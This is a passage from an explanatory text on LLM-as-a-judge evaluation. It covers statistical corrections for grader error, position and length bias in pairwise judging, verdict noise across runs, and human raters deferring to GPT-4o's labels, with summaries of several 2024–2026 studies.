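*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on MMLU-Pro questions. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead according to each of two graders.

| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 as grader |
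|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Same acceptance rates for both systems | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate acceptance rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, a recent relative of control variates | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its 95% intervals excluded zero. With separate acceptance rates, the intervals were at least about 100 points wide. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, but it greatly overestimated the lead.

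The graders barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. Mistral Large's acceptance rate was only 9 percentage points higher for Gemma's correct answers than for its wrong ones, compared with 38 points for Qwen's. The correction divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies any error in the pass rate. An error of 3 points becomes 4 points if the gap is 75 points, but 30 points if the gap is 10.

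These graders were unusually poor, but the shared correction also failed on mathematics, where the graders did better and showed no clear difference in how they treated the two systems. The systems were almost equally accurate, yet the correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one grader and 5.7 with the other. Fiedler recommends reporting each system's acceptance rates separately, with margins of error, and making weaker claims when these figures look bad.

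To compare two systems, organisers can have people give the four-way label on a random sample of questions and then adjust the lead itself. If the human labels put A ahead by 8 points on the sample, and the grader's labels put A ahead by 5 points on the sample and 6 on the whole test, the best estimate of A's lead is slightly above 8. This method works even if the grader makes different mistakes with each system.

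### Position bias in language models

A model that compares two answers can show position bias, favouring the left or the right one, which can't happen when a grader marks one answer at a time. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, showed twelve models 2,205 pairs of answers in both orders. The models chose the better answer or a tie on five criteria, including truthfulness and overall quality, so these are preference judgements.

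| Model | First position won both times | Second position won both times | Same verdict both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Average of all twelve | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

On average, the models were clearly biased towards the first position, but most of that bias came from the weaker models. The strongest models had little bias, and GPT-5 slightly favoured the second position. The study was published in November 2026 but included no model newer than GPT-5, so it doesn't show how current models behave.

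The human labels also can't show whether people are less biased than models. The annotators chose the first answer in 58% to 64% of decisive judgements on every criterion except safety. That could be position bias, or the better answers may have come first more often. Each pair had a label from only one person, who saw it in one order, so the labels can't separate the two explanations.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 150,000 comparisons by 15 models and found that the direction of the bias can change with the task, even for the same model. The bias also depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers.

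Organisers can guard against the bias by having the model judge every pair in both orders. A model normally handles each request without access to the last one, so its first verdict can't influence its second, and the second request costs little. A person may remember the first verdict and has to be paid again. Shi and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the winner changed with the order. In a correctness check, a person should look at any pair whose verdict changed.

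A model's verdicts can also change from one run to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and their order varied at random, so position bias may explain some of the changes. Taking the majority verdict from several runs reduces this noise.

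Neither swapping nor repetition removes a model's other biases. In *PRIMEAPE*, ten of the twelve models chose the longer answer more often than people did, and most of those tested on answers from their own model family favoured those answers. Ho and colleagues found no such favouritism on short factual answers, probably because graders rely less on preference when they have a reference answer. In *PRIMEAPE*, a majority vote of the five best models was no better than the best single model, and the five agreed with each other more than with people.

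### When people see the model's verdict first

At a 2024 TREC competition, systems answered questions in several sentences and cited a source for each sentence. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had people judge whether the cited passage supported each sentence fully, partly or not at all. On 22 topics, people judged without seeing GPT-4o's label, and their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. On 14 other topics, they saw GPT-4o's label first, and their labels matched it 72% of the time.

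Some of the increase may come from the topics, because Thakur and colleagues tested the two methods on different sets of topics. GPT-4o chose "partial support", the most disputed label, for 36% of the sentences in the first set and 32% in the second. That difference is too small to explain much of a 16-point rise, but the second set may also have been easier in other ways.

Seeing GPT-4o's label may have made people more accurate. Human judges sometimes missed supporting information in the middle or at the end of a passage, and a label they disagreed with could prompt them to reread the passage. But they may also have deferred to GPT-4o, especially on borderline cases. They didn't accept every label. They changed "full support" to "no support" for 6.3% of sentences, about as often as the two labels had conflicted when people judged without seeing GPT-4o's label (5.9%).

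Thakur and colleagues asked another person to rejudge 537 of the answers on which GPT-4o and the original human judge disagreed, without seeing the earlier labels. This person matched GPT-4o on about half of them and the original judge on about a third. That suggests many of the original human labels were wrong, but it can't rule out that judges deferred to GPT-4o on other answers, because deferring produces agreement and this check covered only disagreements.

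An invented example shows why agreement alone can't answer the question. Suppose each item is either right or wrong, people working alone judge 80% of items correctly, the model judges 85% correctly, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the people's. The table compares people who copy the model's verdict half the time with people who reread the item when they disagree with the model and change their verdict only if it was wrong.

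| | Working alone | Copying half the time | Rereading after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 71% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Human accuracy where the model is right | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Human accuracy where the model is wrong | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Human accuracy overall | 80% | 82.5% | 94.5% |

Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases. Copying even improves overall accuracy, because the model is slightly more accurate than the human raters. The clearest difference is on items the model gets wrong, where copying halves the raters' accuracy.

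To tell the two explanations apart, organisers should randomly decide, for each item and rater, whether to show the model's verdict. Someone who hasn't seen the model's or the raters' verdicts should research the right answer for every item, including those on which everyone agrees. The test needs plenty of items that the model gets wrong. If there are too few, organisers can show deliberately wrong verdicts on some items, after telling raters that some verdicts may be wrong.

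A simpler safeguard is to have raters record their own verdict before they see the model's, then let them revise it. Keeping both verdicts lets the organisers check whether the changes were improvements. Dietz, in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also argues for putting human judgement first, but divides the work differently. People decide which facts a good answer must contain, and the model looks for those facts in every answer. Dietz describes a prototype but has not tested whether it produces better labels.

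If the human labels are meant to measure the grader's mistakes, the raters shouldn't see its verdicts. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts relabelled a sample of the graders' decisions without seeing the graders' labels or knowing which model had produced each output. The graders agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.
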